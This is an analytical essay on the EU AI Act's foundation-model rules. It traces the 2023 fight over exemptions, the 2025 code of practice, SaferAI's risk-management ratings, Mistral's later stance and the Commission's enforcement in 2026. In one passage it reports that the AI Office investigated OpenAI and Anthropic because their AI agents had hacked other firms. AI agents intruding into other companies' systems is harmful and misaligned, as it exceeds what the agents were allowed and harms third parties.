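Hacker welcomed the deal as a step in the right direction but called the minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted cybersecurity, red-teaming and safeguards against illegal output for every foundation model. He argued on economic grounds that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should have to do so. A developer can fix a flaw once, while a thousand downstream providers would each have to fix it separately. He also wanted the threshold for systemic risk lowered to 10^24 FLOPs, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

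Hacker's criticism is strongest on open models. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), on Verfassungsblog, he used Mixtral as his example. It matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks, but anyone could download it and remove its safety features. The Act did nothing about this below the upper tier. A company could release a model that gave instructions for making a bomb, as Mistral had done in September, without breaching its duties under Article 53. Hacker wanted to ban open release above about 10^23 operations and allow access only through the developer's own servers. This would have ended much of Mistral's business as it then stood. The lower threshold he proposed for systemic risk would have made less difference to the company, since both models in the worked example fall below 10^24.

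*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also argues that a fixed compute threshold would become a poorer guide to capability over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones. The European AI Forum had made a similar complaint in October. The Commission can partly remedy the problem, but only if it uses its powers to change the threshold and designate individual models.

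Agence Europe, by contrast, wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" despite pressure from the three governments. Svenja Hahn, a liberal German MEP who had worked on the act, also claimed success, but because the negotiators had been able to "prevent massive overregulation" (Reuters, *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act*, 2023).

These verdicts use different baselines. Compared with the non-paper, the deal was a clear defeat for France, Germany and Italy, because it imposed binding safety duties, backed by fines, on the most capable models. It was also a large retreat from Parliament's June text. In practice, Mistral got close to what it had asked for, at least until it trained a much larger model.

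### Did the opponents' campaign change the result?

Given the timing, the campaign may have had some influence. Its letters and op-eds appeared in the last weeks of November, and the December deal kept the binding rules that the signatories had defended. The final threshold was also stricter than the one Spain had proposed on 28 November. But other groups were also applying pressure, on both sides. On 27 November, the day the Le Monde op-ed appeared, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments to stop delaying the law. On the same day, according to Agence Europe, six technology and industry organisations wrote to the negotiators asking for a process of "co-regulation" for foundation models.

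A simpler explanation for the outcome is that Parliament already wanted binding duties. It had voted for them in June, and its negotiators had rejected weak ones before the non-paper existed. The Commission's text of 19 November already had an upper tier, and Spain's draft, which included legal duties, reached the ambassadors only a day after the op-ed. Bertuzzi attributes the result to Parliament's unity. MEPs thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller companies. Bengio and colleagues had made the same argument in their op-ed, but Parliament had taken its position earlier. Bertuzzi attributes the collapse of French resistance in January to coalition politics in Berlin, Italy's G7 presidency and disagreement between ministries in Paris, and does not mention the open letters.

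The campaign may still have made it harder for Parliament to give way or for wavering governments to join France. Nobody has produced evidence that would settle this, such as a negotiator saying that a letter changed their position.

The clearest sign of outside influence predates the campaign. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, with suggesting compute as a way to identify the most capable models. It also cites a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a compute threshold. Spain's draft used the same figure.

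Nothing comparable connects Campos or SaferAI to the text. No reaction to the deal from either is documented, and Bertuzzi's and Agence Europe's accounts of how the member states came to accept it do not mention them.

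## How the rules and the parties have fared since 2024

The Act sets model providers' duties in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Developers, experts and officials argued over that code for the first year after the law took effect.

### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote the code in about ten months. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk he gave that August, Campos (2025) described three working groups, more than ten workshops with model providers and the participation of every Western developer of frontier models, the most capable ones. Nine experts ran the process, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Le Monde op-ed against the exemption in 2023. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay of about two months, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the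 law firm Paul, Weiss.

Campos did not claim that SaferAI had helped draft the code. He said that SaferAI had earlier published its own framework for managing AI risk, and that the code had largely improved on it.

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. On Campos's account, those providers have to do the following:

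1. Write a safety and security framework that explains how the company will manage risk. It has to be "state of the art", a standard that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can raise over time.
2. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others and describe concrete scenarios of harm.
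3. Analyse each risk by testing the model and estimating the likelihood of harm. A range is enough, such as a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people.
4. Compare the results with limits set in advance. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold back the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Choose safeguards that meet certain goals. One goal is to stop anyone short of a state from stealing the model, including the company's own employees.
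6. Send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release. It covers how the model should behave, why the remaining risk is acceptable and what outside evaluators found, with a small random sample of test results.
7. Make an executive responsible for each risk, and set up an oversight committee and an internal audit.
8. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. If someone uses it to break into a country's critical infrastructure, the provider has two days.

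The code is voluntary and creates no legal duties of its own. Unlike the code of conduct proposed in 2023, it does not replace the duties in the law, so a company that refuses to sign still has to obey them. Meta, for example, is not among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the Act still applies to it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Signing makes the Commission's demands more predictable, because the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

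Campos called the code a major success. He expected the largest change to be in companies' internal governance and thought most of the commitments would be in effect by mid-2026. His main criticism was that the drafters had cut whistleblower protection from the final version after keeping it in three drafts. He suspected pressure from a large company but said he wasn't sure. He expected the least careful developers to do the minimum and doubted that the EU alone could change that.

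In the talk, Campos said he had spoken to company representatives and was surprised by how much more seriously they took the code than any voluntary pledge. He thought regulation works by making safety a higher priority for companies. This is the closest he is known to have come to saying why developers need binding duties, though he said it nearly two years after the 2023 dispute and based it on private conversations. He also had an interest in the code's success, since SaferAI works on risk modelling and risk estimation, the areas where he said new research could most easily shape what companies do.

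### SaferAI's ratings of companies

SaferAI began grading companies' risk management before the code existed. TIME reported the first results on 2 October 2024 in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). SaferAI gave six companies a score out of 5 for how they searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks. It relied on what the companies had published and did no testing of its own. Campos said the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments did such assessments themselves. By then SaferAI's main funders were Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

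A second round came out in July 2025 (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Stelling, Murray and four colleagues, including Campos, later set out the new method in full in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded only the safety frameworks that companies had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish, because a framework, unlike a research paper, is a lasting commitment. Their 65 criteria come from SaferAI's own risk-management framework and draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent on one where it could hardly be better. A firm promise earns more than a phrase like "we may consider".

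The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight. Anthropic's overall score of 34 percent, for instance, is the average of 26 for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance. The median score for the twelve companies was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 51 percent.

| Company | October 2024 | 2025 study |
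|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 16% |
| Mistral | "Very weak" | No framework to grade |

Mistral has no score in the later study because it had not published a framework, although it had promised one at Seoul. Five other companies had not published theirs either. Mistral's case is useful evidence on the 2023 proposal, which relied on publicity to make developers keep to a code. SaferAI publicly rated the company's risk management as very weak in October 2024, but more than a year later Stelling and colleagues still had no framework from it to grade. Twelve companies did publish frameworks, so voluntary promises have some effect, but the study found that some of those companies had since weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

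The ratings are open to several objections, most of which the researchers raise themselves. SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42 and then ranked it third, with 24 percent, a conflict of interest that the study discloses. The scores also measure what companies promise, not what they do. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also score well for having a process even if the process is bad.

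The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it also counted things like published safety research. The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since other industries took decades to develop the practices SaferAI looks for. Neither point affects the finding about Mistral, which depends only on whether a document exists.

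The Future of Life Institute also rated Mistral poorly. It gave Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek an F, and none of the nine companies more than a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute had campaigned against the 2023 exemption, so it was hardly a neutral judge of Mistral, though seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. They worked largely from public material and a survey, which Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grade may therefore reflect how little Mistral discloses as much as how it manages risk.

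### Mistral since the deal

Mistral had lobbied in the name of European independence, so its partnership with Microsoft in February 2024 was embarrassing. Its later statements on the Act were critical, but less alarmed than those of 2023. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in March of that year that Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on the technology. But he said it was "in a workable state" and that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem. He was more worried about the fragmented European market and whether European companies were ambitious enough in adopting AI.

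Four months later Mensch joined the heads of other European companies in an open letter that asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the model rules, and by 1 August 2025 Mistral was among the first signatories of the code, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). The Commission's list records an exception for xAI but none for Mistral, so Mistral has accepted all three chapters. Signing was consistent with having asked for a delay, because a company that has to comply anyway may as well choose the easier route. But Mistral's decision to sign is hard to reconcile with the idea that the duties threatened its survival.

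At his hearing before the French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, Mensch returned to his older complaints. According to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, he objected to having many overlapping laws, enforced by a different authority in each of the 27 member states. That is a fair description of data protection law, but not of the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces for the whole EU. He also argued that new rules benefit whoever has the most lobbyists in Brussels, and that this is the Americans. The deputies did not ask him about Mistral's own lobbying in 2023 or its talks with Microsoft at the time.

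A deputy asked Mensch whether Mythos, a model from Anthropic, was as powerful as people said. Mensch accused a competitor of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, and said that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities that Mythos had reportedly uncovered. That claim makes his 2023 comparison of language models with the programming language C harder to defend. Cyberattack is one of the four risks that the code's safety chapter requires companies to assess.

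The chapter applies to Mistral only if one of its models counts as posing systemic risk. The company can afford to train such a model, since Mensch told the inquiry that it was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026.

On 9 November 2026 Mistral made another voluntary promise when it signed the declaration from President Macron's meeting on the safety of advanced AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ten companies and six countries signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but Google and Meta were not. The declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth.

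The French government's position has moved further than Mistral's. The Paris Call treats the models, not only their applications, as a source of risk, and Macron said it would make model developers take responsibility. It is still a commitment without penalties, the method France preferred in 2023. Of the three governments behind the non-paper, only France signed the call.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

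The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. It gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These include the models Mistral released during the 2023 dispute.

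The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a complaints channel for downstream providers and a secure tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool partly fills the gap Campos had criticised, though a way to report violations does not by itself protect whistleblowers from their employers.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's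 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Mistral was one of them.

The requests followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such cases. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No fine under the model rules is known so far. In August 2025, Campos thought Meta might face one within 12 to 18 months if it kept refusing to cooperate.

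Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main changes concern uses of AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new bans, as well as later deadlines (now in 2027 and 2028) for many high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's summary, the amendments also give the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, so the same regulator oversees a product like ChatGPT and the model inside it.

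The rules for the models themselves appear unchanged. On 3 August, a week after the amendments took effect, the European Commission described the same requirements for documentation, copyright and training summaries as the original law. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), published the same day, gives the same maximum fine as before.

The companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 got one for many high-risk uses but not for models. France, Germany and Italy had wanted almost the reverse in 2023. The Commission can now fine a developer over its model, while many of the companies that use such models for high-risk purposes have no duties under the high-risk rules until at least 2027.
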